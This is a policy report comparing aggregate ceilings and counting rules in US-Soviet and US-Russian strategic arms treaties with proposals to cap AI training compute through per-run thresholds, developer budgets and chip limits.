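# Total limits with a free choice of forces in strategic arms treaties, and what they show about capping AI compute

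## How strategic arms treaties came to limit totals, and why AI proposals look back at them

Strategic arms treaties limited the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, aimed at each other. The two governments signed the first treaty in 1972, and the last expired in February 2026. Most of the treaties relied on an aggregate ceiling, which is one limit on several kinds of weapon added together. Each government could choose how to divide its permitted total among land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers, an arrangement known as freedom to mix.

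More recently, AI policy researchers have proposed limits on the computing power used to train AI systems, and several cite the arms treaties as precedent. Most of these proposals limit each training run separately. A few would count all the computing power a developer uses over some period, which is much closer to what the treaties did.

### The weapons in the count

A delivery vehicle carries a nuclear weapon to its target, and the treaties covered three kinds. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land. The 1979 SALT II treaty, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, defines its range as more than 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is launched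 from a tube in a submarine. A heavy bomber is a long-range aircraft such as the American B-52 or the Soviet Tupolev-95. A missile's launcher is the silo, vehicle or submarine tube it is fired from. Some of the treaties counted launchers, some counted missiles, and some counted both.

The warhead is the explosive device. On a ballistic missile it rides inside a re-entry vehicle, a shell that protects it as it falls through the atmosphere. Each re-entry vehicle holds one warhead, but a missile can carry several re-entry vehicles and send each to a different target. This payload is called a MIRV, for "multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles". By May 1979 the two sides had flight-tested ICBMs with as many as ten re-entry vehicles and SLBMs with as many as fourteen. The number of warheads could therefore rise many times over while the number of missiles stayed the same.

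A deployed missile sits ready on its launcher, and a deployed bomber is in service. Non-deployed weapons are in storage, under repair or at a test range. The warhead limits applied to deployed weapons, so none of the warhead figures below covers a country's whole stockpile. Under New START, the last of the treaties, a warhead removed from its missile and stored in a bunker no longer counted, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

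### From a freeze to a total

The first agreement, the Interim Agreement of May 1972, had no aggregate ceiling. It was half of the outcome of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), and it froze each kind of launcher roughly where it stood. The United States kept its 1,054 ICBM silos and the Soviet Union its 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, and separate limits covered submarine tubes. The agreement allowed a little trading between kinds. If they dismantled a matching number of older launchers, the Soviet Union could go from 740 submarine tubes to 950 and the United States from 656 to 710. The agreement ignored bombers and set no limit on warheads, so both governments could go on fitting MIRVs to the launchers they had frozen.

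American negotiators wanted equal numbers in the next treaty. The two sides' forces differed in make-up, and according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, they disagreed widely on what to include and how to measure equality. President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev got past this at Vladivostok in November 1974 by agreeing on a single total for all delivery vehicles. Each side could have 2,400, of which up to 1,320 could be missiles with MIRVs. Within that total, each side would be "free to determine the composition of the aggregate", in the words of the US State Department's *Aide-Mémoire* recording the deal, although neither could build new land-based ICBM launchers.

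Ford defended the deal at a news conference on 2 December, which *The Department of State Bulletin* (1974) printed. Soviet missiles had more throw-weight, the load a missile can carry toward its target, while American planners had years earlier chosen smaller and more accurate missiles. An equal total let both sides keep the forces they preferred, and Ford called equality the only basis on which agreement was possible. Reporters asked how the deal capped the arms race when heavier missiles can carry more warheads. Ford replied that it did cap delivery vehicles and MIRVed missiles, and that the United States could build heavier missiles too if it wanted. His reply addressed the concern about falling behind but did little to address concern about the number of warheads in the world. Ford also spoke of an obligation to keep American forces up to the ceiling, so the limit was already serving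 as a target.

Negotiators spent the next decades closing the gap the reporters had found.

| Agreement | Date | Main totals for each side | Legal fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 26 May 1972 | No combined total. ICBM silos: US 1,054, USSR 1,618. Submarine tubes: US 710, USSR 950 | In force, with a term to October 1977 |
| Vladivostok understanding | 23–24 November 1974 | 2,400 delivery vehicles, up to 1,320 of them missiles with MIRVs | A framework for SALT II, never itself a treaty |
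| SALT II | 18 June 1979 | 2,400 delivery vehicles, then 2,250 from January 1981 | Never ratified; both sides said they would observe it, until the US dropped its commitment in May 1986 |
| START I | 31 July 1991 | 1,600 delivery vehicles; 6,000 warheads | In force from 5 December 1994 to 5 December 2009 |
| START II | 3 January 1993 | 3,000–3,500 warheads | Never in force; Russia renounced it on 14 June 2002 |
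| Moscow Treaty (SORT) | 24 May 2002 | 1,700–2,200 warheads by the end of 2012 | In force from 1 June 2003 to 5 February 2011 |
| New START | 8 April 2010 | 1,550 warheads; 700 deployed delivery vehicles; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not | In force from 5 February 2011 to 5 February 2026 |

SALT II wrote the Vladivostok figures into a treaty and again gave each party the right to decide the composition of its total, subject to smaller limits within it. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty. Each government still said it would observe the treaty as long as the other did. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan ended the American commitment, citing Soviet violations.

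START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, was the first of the series to limit warheads. Its text, in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, also caps the total throw-weight of each side's missiles at 3,600 tonnes, the quantity Ford's questioners had asked about. Each side had three years to get down to 2,100 delivery vehicles and 9,150 warheads, five years to reach 1,900 and 7,950, and seven to reach the final limits of 1,600 and 6,000. Between those dates, each government could choose what to retire first, such as old submarines or old silos.

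START II would have gone further and banned MIRVs on land-based missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The record suggests that the treaty failed because of disagreement over missile defence, rather than because it cut so deeply into freedom to mix. Russia had tied its ratification to missile defence agreements that Congress never approved as a package, and it renounced START II a day after the United States left the 1972 treaty limiting such defences, according to the Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance*.

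The Moscow Treaty, also known as the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty or SORT, limited warheads but not launchers. Its operative article, reprinted in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, gives one range for warheads and leaves each party to determine the composition and structure of its forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia entered the talks wanting definitions and counting rules like those in the START treaties.

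### New START's three totals

New START brought the detail back in a lighter form. Seven years after entry into force, on 5 February 2018, three ceilings took effect for each side:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, with each bomber charged as one warhead;
- 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers;
- 800 ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed together.

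The limit of 800 included empty launchers and idle bombers, which the limit of 700 did not. It was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve of them that it could load quickly if it decided to abandon the treaty. For example, when a submarine's missiles were unloaded for an overhaul, its tubes stopped counting toward the 700 but still counted toward the 800.

Article II of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* sets three limits and then gives each party the "right to determine for itself the composition and structure of its strategic offensive arms". Suppose a government deploys 400 ICBMs with one warhead each, 60 bombers and 240 SLBMs, which reaches the limit of 700. The ICBMs account for 400 warheads and the bombers for 60, which leaves 1,090 for the SLBMs, or about four and a half per missile. If the government later retires 100 ICBMs,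 it may replace them with 100 SLBMs or bombers without asking the other side, provided that it stays within the limits of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and 1,550 warheads.

The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) reports that both parties met the limits on time. Russia suspended its implementation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 without a replacement.

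### Compute, runs and budgets

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the parameters little by little until the model performs well. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, which was close to the state of the art in the summer of 2025.

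Developers do this arithmetic on AI chips, which are processors designed for the purpose. A common yardstick is the Nvidia H100, which can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second in a standard 16-bit number format. People measure a mixed collection of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its speed. That speed determines how long the collection takes to reach a given total of FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 16 H100s running at half their peak speed in a faster 8-bit format. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years.

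Those two figures are the thresholds in the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote for the United States, China and as many other countries as would join. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. These are per-run thresholds, which compare the size of each run with a fixed number. Thresholds of this kind already exist in legislation, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes them as a first filter for models that may carry high risk. There is no agreement on where to set them. Of the eight proposals in another survey, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), four would ban runs above a stated size, and their limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

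A compute budget instead caps all the training compute that one developer or country uses in a stated period, however many runs that involves. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, describes a similar measure called a "FLOP cap". A regulator would allow an actor a set number of operations per period, for example 10^21 a month, and reset the allowance at intervals or after an audit. Shared cloud facilities could allocate the allowance, or the chips themselves could count the operations. Barnett's results also suggest that such a cap would have limited effect. Of 36 technical innovations behind two well-known families of open models, about half took less compute to develop than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so even a very tight cap would not have prevented them. The estimates cover only published experiments, and including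 failed attempts would raise them.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) is the newest proposal for counting compute across a whole organisation. A company would log every job on its chips, convert the chip-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, and publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much went to each purpose. An outside auditor would check the figures. To slow down, the company would shift compute away from making its models more capable. In the paper's example, that work falls from 66% of the company's compute to 20%. The limit is on a share of compute rather than an absolute number of FLOP, but the accounting works like a budget because every chip-hour has to be assigned to a purpose.

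### Why a per-run threshold invites splitting

Suppose a country bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a developer wants to spend 3 × 10^24 FLOP on a model. The developer can split the training into four runs of 0.75 × 10^24 FLOP, starting each new run from the model saved at the end of the last one. Each run is within the limit, but together they use the amount that the ban forbids in a single run. In general, a threshold T on each run allows up to n × T over n runs, and the developer chooses n. A yearly budget B limits the sum itself, so the developer gains nothing by splitting the work.

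This works only if the pieces build on one another, since four unrelated small models do not make one large one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes model expansion, in which a developer trains a small model, adds new untrained parts to it and then trains only those. Each stage can fall below a threshold that the two together exceed. In one experiment the paper reports, models grown from a smaller one needed about half the compute to match models trained from scratch, so developers have reason to use the method even where there is no rule to avoid. Lawyers can respond by defining a run so that successive stages are added together. Scher and colleagues take a partial step by setting a lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of existing models. But a definition that counts all the compute that went into a model is already partway to a limit on total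 compute.

A compute budget alone does not limit the size of each training run. A developer with enough compute for a hundred modest models could use all of it to train one. Someone who fears what a single very capable system might do will want a limit on each run as well, much as arms negotiators put sublimits inside their totals.

### What AI proposals take from the treaties

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped each underground nuclear test at 150 kilotons, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their limit on individual training runs. They cite START I because it set a limit below what the parties already had, which obliged each side to give up more than four thousand warheads. They also cite its exchange of data on where the weapons were and the hundreds of inspections that followed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies for AI policy, likewise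 cites the START treaties for their inspections and for inspectors' round-the-clock monitoring of certain facilities.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how a cap on training compute might end, and looks for precedents in START and other arms and environmental agreements. Finke finds that none of them names particular criteria that would void the whole treaty. Finke's proposed limit would rise in steps as the parties met agreed conditions, whereas START I's limits fell in steps. It follows Scher and colleagues in limiting the compute used to train an AI, so its basic design resembles that of the test ban. These authors have adopted the treaties' declarations and inspections more readily than the aggregate ceiling those methods supported.

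The arms treaties are only a design precedent. No treaty capping compute exists. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their agreement is absent, and in October 2026 Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, was still arguing about how Washington might get Beijing to accept any deal on the pace of AI. The treaties can show how two governments that distrusted each other defined a total, divided it as they liked and checked each other's figures, but not whether anyone would accept a cap on compute or whether a cap would make AI safer. There is a parallel with 1974, though, in Salib's argument that China will not sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place.

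## Choosing what to total: launchers, warheads, chips or operations

Two governments have to agree on what a ceiling counts before they can negotiate its size. Arms negotiators started with launchers, which they could count from space, and took almost twenty years to reach a treaty that also counted warheads, which do the damage. A compute ceiling could count chips or the operations they perform. Chips are easier to count, for much the same reason as launchers. Operations pose a problem that warheads did not, because they leave nothing to count once a chip has performed them.

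### Why SALT counted launchers

The SALT agreements gave neither side the right to inspect the other's forces, so each relied on its own satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means. These could pick out missile silos and submarine launch tubes, which are hard to hide. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal 1982), a report for the US Congress, attributes SALT I's choice of launchers partly to these limits on monitoring. Once a missile is in its launcher, only a physical inspection can show for certain how many re-entry vehicles it carries, and the owner could add more after the inspectors left.

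Missiles were hard to count too. *The Fateful Illusions of SALT II* (1979), a magazine article attacking the treaty, complained that satellites cannot see through a factory roof. By its account, the Soviet Union had taken 1,200 older ICBMs out of their silos to make room for newer ones, and Western intelligence did not know where most of them had gone. A missile without a launcher is less of a threat, but some Soviet silos could be reloaded because compressed gas pushed the missile out before its engines lit. The article reports an estimate of two hours for a second launch, while Lowenthal found American intelligence agencies still divided over how fast silos could be reloaded. SALT II banned rapid-reload systems and the storage of surplus ICBMs at launch sites, which made a count of silos a better guide to how many missiles a side could fire.

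Monitoring was only part of the reason for leaving warheads out. The working paper *Diverting the Arms Race* describes a fight between State Department officials who wanted to ban MIRVs and opponents in the White House and the Pentagon. President Richard Nixon's administration hoped that MIRVs would restore American nuclear superiority. The United States had deployed no additional strategic missiles since 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*, but it was fitting MIRVs to the ones it had. A freeze on launchers therefore did little to constrain it. A government's choice of what to count can reflect where it is ahead as well as what it can verify.

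### How MIRVs led to a second total

While each missile carried one warhead, counting launchers also gave a rough count of warheads. Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos. To aim a warhead at every enemy silo, an attacker must fire all 1,000 missiles and has none left. If every missile carries ten warheads, 100 missiles can cover the same silos, and the attacker keeps 900. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* criticises the SALT approach on these grounds, arguing that multiple warheads favour whoever strikes first, even when forces are equal.

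Critics had complained for years about counting launchers. The essay *The SALT Process* describes a land-based launcher as "a hole in the ground" and points out that it is warheads that kill people. Henry Kissinger, who had led American policy in the talks, told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) calls this the closest he came to second-guessing his record.

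SALT II kept launchers as the unit and limited warheads indirectly. Each side could have up to 1,200 launchers for missiles with MIRVs, and the treaty capped the number of re-entry vehicles on each missile, at fourteen for an SLBM. A side that put all 1,200 of those missiles on submarines could in theory have deployed 16,800 warheads, more than twice the roughly 7,500 ballistic missile warheads that Lowenthal gives as the actual level in 1982. The treaty's upper bound on warheads was therefore too high to force any reduction.

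In May 1982, President Reagan proposed limiting warheads directly, to 5,000 on no more than 850 missiles for each side. Lowenthal described this as a change in the "units of account" and warned that it would need either strict rules for how many warheads to count for each missile or more intrusive inspection. Lowenthal doubted that the Soviet Union would accept the inspections and thought the United States might refuse them too. START I, signed in 1991, used both counting rules and intrusive inspections.

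START I and New START capped both delivery vehicles and warheads, while the Moscow Treaty was an exception and capped only warheads. A party that retired missiles but kept their silos could secretly reload the silos. Lowenthal therefore expected any cut in missiles to require the destruction of surplus launchers. Under existing procedures, crews would strip out a silo's cables, blow it up and fill the hole with dirt, or cut the launch-tube section out of a submarine and weld the remaining hull together. Lowenthal also noted that as forces shrink, fewer hidden weapons are enough to upset the balance. A launcher total is therefore more important when the warhead total is low.

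### Throw-weight as a third unit

A warhead count treats a small, inaccurate warhead as equal to a large, accurate one. James Schlesinger, the US defense secretary in the mid-1970s, thought this made the United States look stronger than it was. According to an official Defense Department history, he argued that the Poseidon submarine missile, despite its MIRVs, could not destroy hardened Soviet silos, and he wanted to use SALT to reduce the Soviet advantage in throw-weight.

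According to Lowenthal, Soviet ICBMs had a combined throw-weight of about 4,500 tonnes in 1982, against about 1,000 for American ones. START I limited each side's ICBMs and SLBMs together to 3,600 tonnes, a fifth less than the 1982 figure for Soviet ICBMs alone. The Soviet side had to give up much more to meet the same ceiling.

The US Department of State's *START Treaty Throw-Weight Protocol* defines how throw-weight is measured. For a missile that releases its re-entry vehicles one after another, throw-weight is the payload plus the weight of the final stage, including its remaining fuel, at the first release. Each missile of a type counts at the greatest throw-weight shown in any flight test of that type. A government could otherwise understate a new missile's throw-weight by testing it with a light load, so the protocol also requires the figure for a new type to be at least what its maker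 calculates it could carry over 11,000 kilometres, or 9,500 for an SLBM.

Checking these figures was harder than counting re-entry vehicles during a test. Monitors had to follow the whole flight and intercept the telemetry, the performance data a missile sends to the ground, which the Soviet Union had sometimes encrypted. The protocol nonetheless relied on national technical means, and it required two pre-announced test flights for every new type.

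Throw-weight measures capacity, which the owner can fill with a few heavy warheads, many light ones or decoys, or leave partly unused. A count of AI chips, weighted by their speed, also measures capacity.

### Warheads are a stock, training compute is a flow

Launchers, warheads and tonnes of throw-weight are stocks, meaning quantities that exist at a given moment, so an inspector with enough access could count them on any day. Training compute is a flow, which accumulates over time. At the end of the year, the chips look the same whether they trained a model or sat idle. The developer has logs, electricity bills and perhaps a finished model, but an inspector could not tell from the model's size how long its training took or how many failed runs came before it.

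Chips are a stock that limits the flow of operations. A developer's operations in a period cannot exceed the number of its chips times the peak speed of each times the length of the period. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses this limit to exempt groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents from monitoring, since an illegally large training run on so few chips would take impractically long.

A hypothetical company, Developer A, has 100,000 H100-equivalents and is allowed to use 5 × 10^26 FLOP for training each year. An H100's peak speed is about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, but no workload keeps every chip at its peak, so this example uses 40% utilisation.

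| Developer A | FLOP a year |
|---|---|
| All chips at peak speed all year | about 3.1 × 10^27 |
| All chips at 40% utilisation all year | about 1.25 × 10^27 |
| Ceiling on training | 5 × 10^26 |

The ceiling is 16% of what the chips could do at peak and 40% of what they would do at the assumed utilisation. Developer A would reach the ceiling after about 146 days if it used every chip for training. It would then have to switch the chips to other work, such as serving customers with models it had already trained.

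A regulator could try to get the same result by limiting chips. With 16,000 H100-equivalents, Developer A could not exceed 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year even at peak speed, so nobody would need to check what the chips were doing. But the company would lose 84,000 chips, most of which it might have used for customers. If the regulator trusted the 40% utilisation figure, it could allow 40,000 chips, but a developer with better utilisation could then exceed the ceiling. Chips also run about twice as fast in an 8-bit number format, which would cut the safe limit to about 8,000.

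If Developer A keeps all its chips, someone has to measure what they do, and gaps in the measurement are hard to make up for later. Inspectors who miss a month at a missile base can still count the missiles when they return. If they lose track of Developer A's chips for 30 days, the company could perform about 10^26 FLOP of training at 40% utilisation, a fifth of its yearly allowance, and a later visit would find the same chips in the same racks. A government with too many warheads can remove some, but a developer that exceeds its allowance can't undo the training and can only offer to use less compute the following year.

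A ceiling on a flow also needs a start date and an end date. If the allowance renews on 1 January, Developer A can use one year's worth from August to December and the next year's from January to May. It would then perform 10^27 FLOP in under ten months without exceeding either year's limit. This kind of timing is not possible under a warhead ceiling, because that ceiling applies every day.

The treaties' reason for keeping two totals also applies to compute. A ceiling on operations leaves Developer A with chips that could exceed it at any time, much as a warhead limit alone would leave a government with empty silos. Scher and colleagues accept that a country could quickly break out of their draft agreement because it lets existing chips keep operating. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The draft keeps the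 chips so that people can continue to use existing AI services, and it relies on monitoring and enforcement to deter a breakout. Developer A could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP for a single run in about seven hours. A ceiling on chips would reduce that danger but would also restrict AI services, a drawback that arms negotiators did not face when they limited silos.

Counting operations has a weakness similar to the one MIRVs created for counting launchers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year as methods improve. At that rate, in two years a model trained under a ceiling of 5 × 10^26 FLOP could match one that takes 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP today. They would prefer to limit the trained system's abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. Their draft therefore restricts both compute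 and research into better methods. Drafters who left research unrestricted would have to keep lowering the ceiling.

### What current proposals cap

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues regulates training runs and clusters. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer must submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the operations needed. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit, and each country must keep a register of such clusters. The draft sets no cap on the number of runs a developer may carry out or the number of chips it may own. Developer A could apply for 500 runs of 10^24 FLOP, enough to use its whole yearly allowance, and the only limit would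 be the inspectors' discretion to refuse.

Four of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* focus on verification methods and do not specify thresholds. The four that set thresholds are the draft by Scher and colleagues, a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "pause button" on AI development, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Bans a training run above | Bans computing speed above | Requires a licence or monitoring above | Caps a developer's total over a period |
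|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of a finished model | No figure | 10^22 FLOP; 16 H100s | No |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure | No |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP per second | No |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP per second | No |

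This report adds the last column because the survey's comparison has no category for a developer's total over a period. Barnett's "FLOP cap", which is not one of these eight, is such a total.

The speed limits come closest to a ceiling on chips. A limit of 10^19 FLOP per second corresponds to about 10,000 H100s, and 10^20 to about 100,000. Developer A's chips, taken as one system, run at 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second, just under Aguirre's limit of 10^20 and almost ten times the limit of 10^19 in *A Narrow Path*. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years on hardware running at 10^19 FLOP per second, and 116 days at 10^20. A speed limit bounds a developer's yearly total only if it covers all the developer's chips together. If it applies to each cluster separately, the developer can raise its total by building more clusters. Two of the eight proposals, Scher et al. and Al Ramiah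 et al., would also cap chip production, which would slow the growth of the world's stock of chips without dividing it among developers.

A different approach limits how a company divides its compute. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the US government require AI companies to use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable, including training, experiments and the use of AI to do research.

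Auditors with access to the company's internal systems would check the division. They would find it hard to tell safety research from capabilities work, so under the proposal they would mainly check that the company publishes the results and most of the code. A company that used its safety allocation to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The project would start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it once the arrangement worked. To keep customer services from becoming a source of training material, companies would also agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside.

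For Developer A, 5% of a year's compute at 40% utilisation is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, an eighth of its ceiling in the example. A percentage limit, however, allows more compute as the company grows, whereas a fixed FLOP limit does not. If Developer A doubled its chips, its compute for capabilities would double too, and with 800,000 chips the 5% would equal the whole 5 × 10^26. The AI Futures Project argues that percentages apply equally to all leading companies and give a government little room to punish one it dislikes. It also concedes that a constant percentage slows AI mostly while it is still relatively weak, when extra time is worth less. Its closing list of other ways to pace AI includes "AI R&D compute" as something to limit and an absolute maximum as a way of limiting it. Together these would amount to a compute budget, but the project does not propose combining them.

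## Writing the rules for counting each item

A limit of 1,550 warheads or 5 × 10^26 FLOP means little until the parties agree how much each missile or chip adds to the total. Arms negotiators sometimes counted a fixed number of warheads for every missile of a given type and sometimes counted the warheads each missile actually carried. Around 2009, the American total was nearly 6,000 warheads under the first method and fewer than 2,000 under the second.

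### SALT II: one test settles the type

SALT II capped launchers for missiles with MIRVs, so each government had to know which of the other's missiles had them. Each side could watch the other's flight tests, so Article II of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) based the count on those tests. If a government had flown a type of missile with two or more independently targetable re-entry vehicles, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if the government had also tested the type with a single warhead. The notes printed with *SALT II* (1979) list seven MIRVed types. Four were Soviet, and the Soviet Union had tested all four with single warheads as well as MIRVs.

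The same logic applied to launchers. Once a silo had held or fired a MIRVed missile, all silos of that type counted toward the MIRV limit, except those used for testing and training. Otherwise a government could have put MIRVed missiles in some of its silos and claimed that other, identical silos held single-warhead missiles.

The rule caused trouble at two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. After the Vladivostok deal, Soviet negotiators in Geneva agreed to count all launchers for their three newest ICBM types toward the MIRV limit of 1,320, but wanted the two fields handled as a special case. Fred Iklé reported this to Kissinger in his *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. The 1979 treaty counts every ICBM launcher at both fields toward the MIRV limit, whatever missile it holds. The treaty doesn't explain why, but the most likely reason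 is that silos for single-warhead missiles there looked the same from above as silos for MIRVed ones. The next clause obliges each side to make any future MIRV launchers distinguishable by "externally observable design features". Any single-warhead missile at the two fields therefore used up a place in the Soviet MIRV allowance.

The rule for aircraft was similar. A plane of a heavy bomber type counted as a heavy bomber unless visible differences showed that it could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev bombers that it used as tankers, and it promised to add such differences to them within six months of the treaty's entry into force, but the treaty never entered into force. For a bomber armed with long-range ballistic missiles, the parties would have counted the largest number of missiles it could carry on one mission instead of the aircraft.

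### START I: a fixed charge for each type

START I limited warheads, but neither side counted them one by one. Each counted the other's silos, submarine tubes and bombers, assumed that every working launcher held a missile, and looked up the number of warheads that a shared database assigned to the type. The Congressional Research Service describes the calculation, which amounts to

total = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

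where n is the number of deployed launchers or bombers of a type and w is the charge for each. This is an attribution rule. For most missiles, w was the largest number of warheads the type had carried in a test. The U.S. State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2009) gives the American figures for 1 January 2009.

| American weapon | Deployed | Warheads charged to each | Total charged |
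|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III ICBM | 550 | Up to 3 | 1,250 |
| Trident I SLBM | 96 | 6 | 576 |
| Trident II SLBM | 336 | 8 | 2,688 |
| Bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles | 94 | 10 | 940 |
| Other heavy bombers | 122 | 1 | 122 |
| All | 1,198 | | 5,576 |

The Minuteman figure averages only 2.3 warheads a missile because START I allowed some "downloading". A government could take warheads off its missiles and lower the number counted for them in the database, but only if it removed the same number from every ICBM at a base, or from every SLBM on the submarines based on one ocean. A uniform reduction is easier to check, since a single missile with too many warheads disproves the claim for the whole base. The treaty also limited how much downloading could lower the count. *New START* (Pifer, 2010) reports that the United States removed more warheads than this limit covered and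 got no credit for the extra ones.

Bombers counted as fewer warheads than they could carry. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles could carry up to 20 and counted as 10 warheads, while a Soviet one could carry up to 16 and counted as 8. A bomber without such missiles counted as one warhead even if it could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles. Pifer writes that American negotiators had pushed for this because bombers are slower than missiles, their crews can turn back, and they have to get past air defences that no treaty limited.

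The method could therefore err in either direction. In *Prague Treaty Cuts Are Modest, Real* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), Jeffrey Lewis cites General Colin Powell's statement to Congress that 6,500 warheads under START I's rules would mean 9,500 real ones. The bomber discount accounted for the gap. By 2009 the count was far above the real number, partly because the United States had taken many warheads off its missiles and partly because equipment stayed in the count until its owner destroyed it by the treaty's procedures. Lewis lists 308 "phantom" delivery vehicles among the 1,189 then counted for the United States: 100 empty silos, 96 tubes on submarines that now carried conventional missiles, 47 B-1 bombers converted to conventional use and 65 B-52s in a storage yard.

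Empty silos may even have raised the count. Between January and July 2009, the number of American delivery vehicles fell by ten, but the warheads attributed to them rose by 340, to 5,916. The January figures list no Peacekeepers, the ten-warhead ICBMs that the United States had retired in 2005, although 50 of their silos still stood. If those silos were counted at the Minuteman's three warheads each in January and at ten each in July, and ten bombers counted at one warhead each were removed, the total would rise by exactly 340. This is conjecture, but it shows how an attributed total can change by hundreds even if no warheads are moved.

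### The Moscow Treaty: each side counts for itself

The Moscow Treaty did not define which warheads its limit covered. The United States counted "operationally deployed" warheads, meaning those loaded on missiles, plus bombs and cruise missiles stored at bomber bases. It left out submarines in overhaul and, according to the Federation of American Scientists in *United States Reaches Moscow Treaty Warhead Limit Early*, hundreds of warheads in storage at missile and submarine bases. Russia rejected the American definition and, according to the Congressional Research Service, counted no bomber weapons, because none were on board its aircraft.

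Under the American definition, moving a bomb from a bomber base to central storage removed it from the total. Kristensen (2010), a nuclear weapons analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, writes that the Air Force moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles this way in the years before 2010. Neither government could make the other use its definition. The treaty required each side to report a total only once, at the end of 2012, and New START replaced it before then.

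### New START: the real load, except on bombers

New START counts the re-entry vehicles actually on each deployed ICBM and SLBM, a method called actual-load counting. Two missiles of the same type can therefore have different counts, and a country can change either count by adding or removing warheads. The US Navy wanted this freedom because it loads different numbers of warheads on its Trident missiles. They carried about four each on average in 2009, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2010), although each could carry up to twelve. If the treaty had assigned a fixed number to each type of missile, warheads the Navy had removed would still have counted toward its limit.

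The parties simplified one part of the count by including every re-entry vehicle on a missile, even those with conventional warheads. Pifer explains that inspectors would otherwise need far more intrusive access to tell a conventional warhead from a nuclear one.

Bombers still counted as a fixed number of warheads, one each. Neither air force normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an inspector who counted the weapons actually on board would find none. The Congressional Research Service calls the figure of one warhead per bomber arbitrary.

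### One arsenal, three totals

| Rule | Missiles | Bombers | American total | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | Fixed charge for each type | 10 or 1 each | 5,916 | July 2009 |
| Moscow Treaty, as the US read it | Warheads really loaded | Weapons stored at bomber bases | 2,126 | May 2009 |
| New START | Re-entry vehicles really loaded | 1 each | 1,800 | February 2011 |

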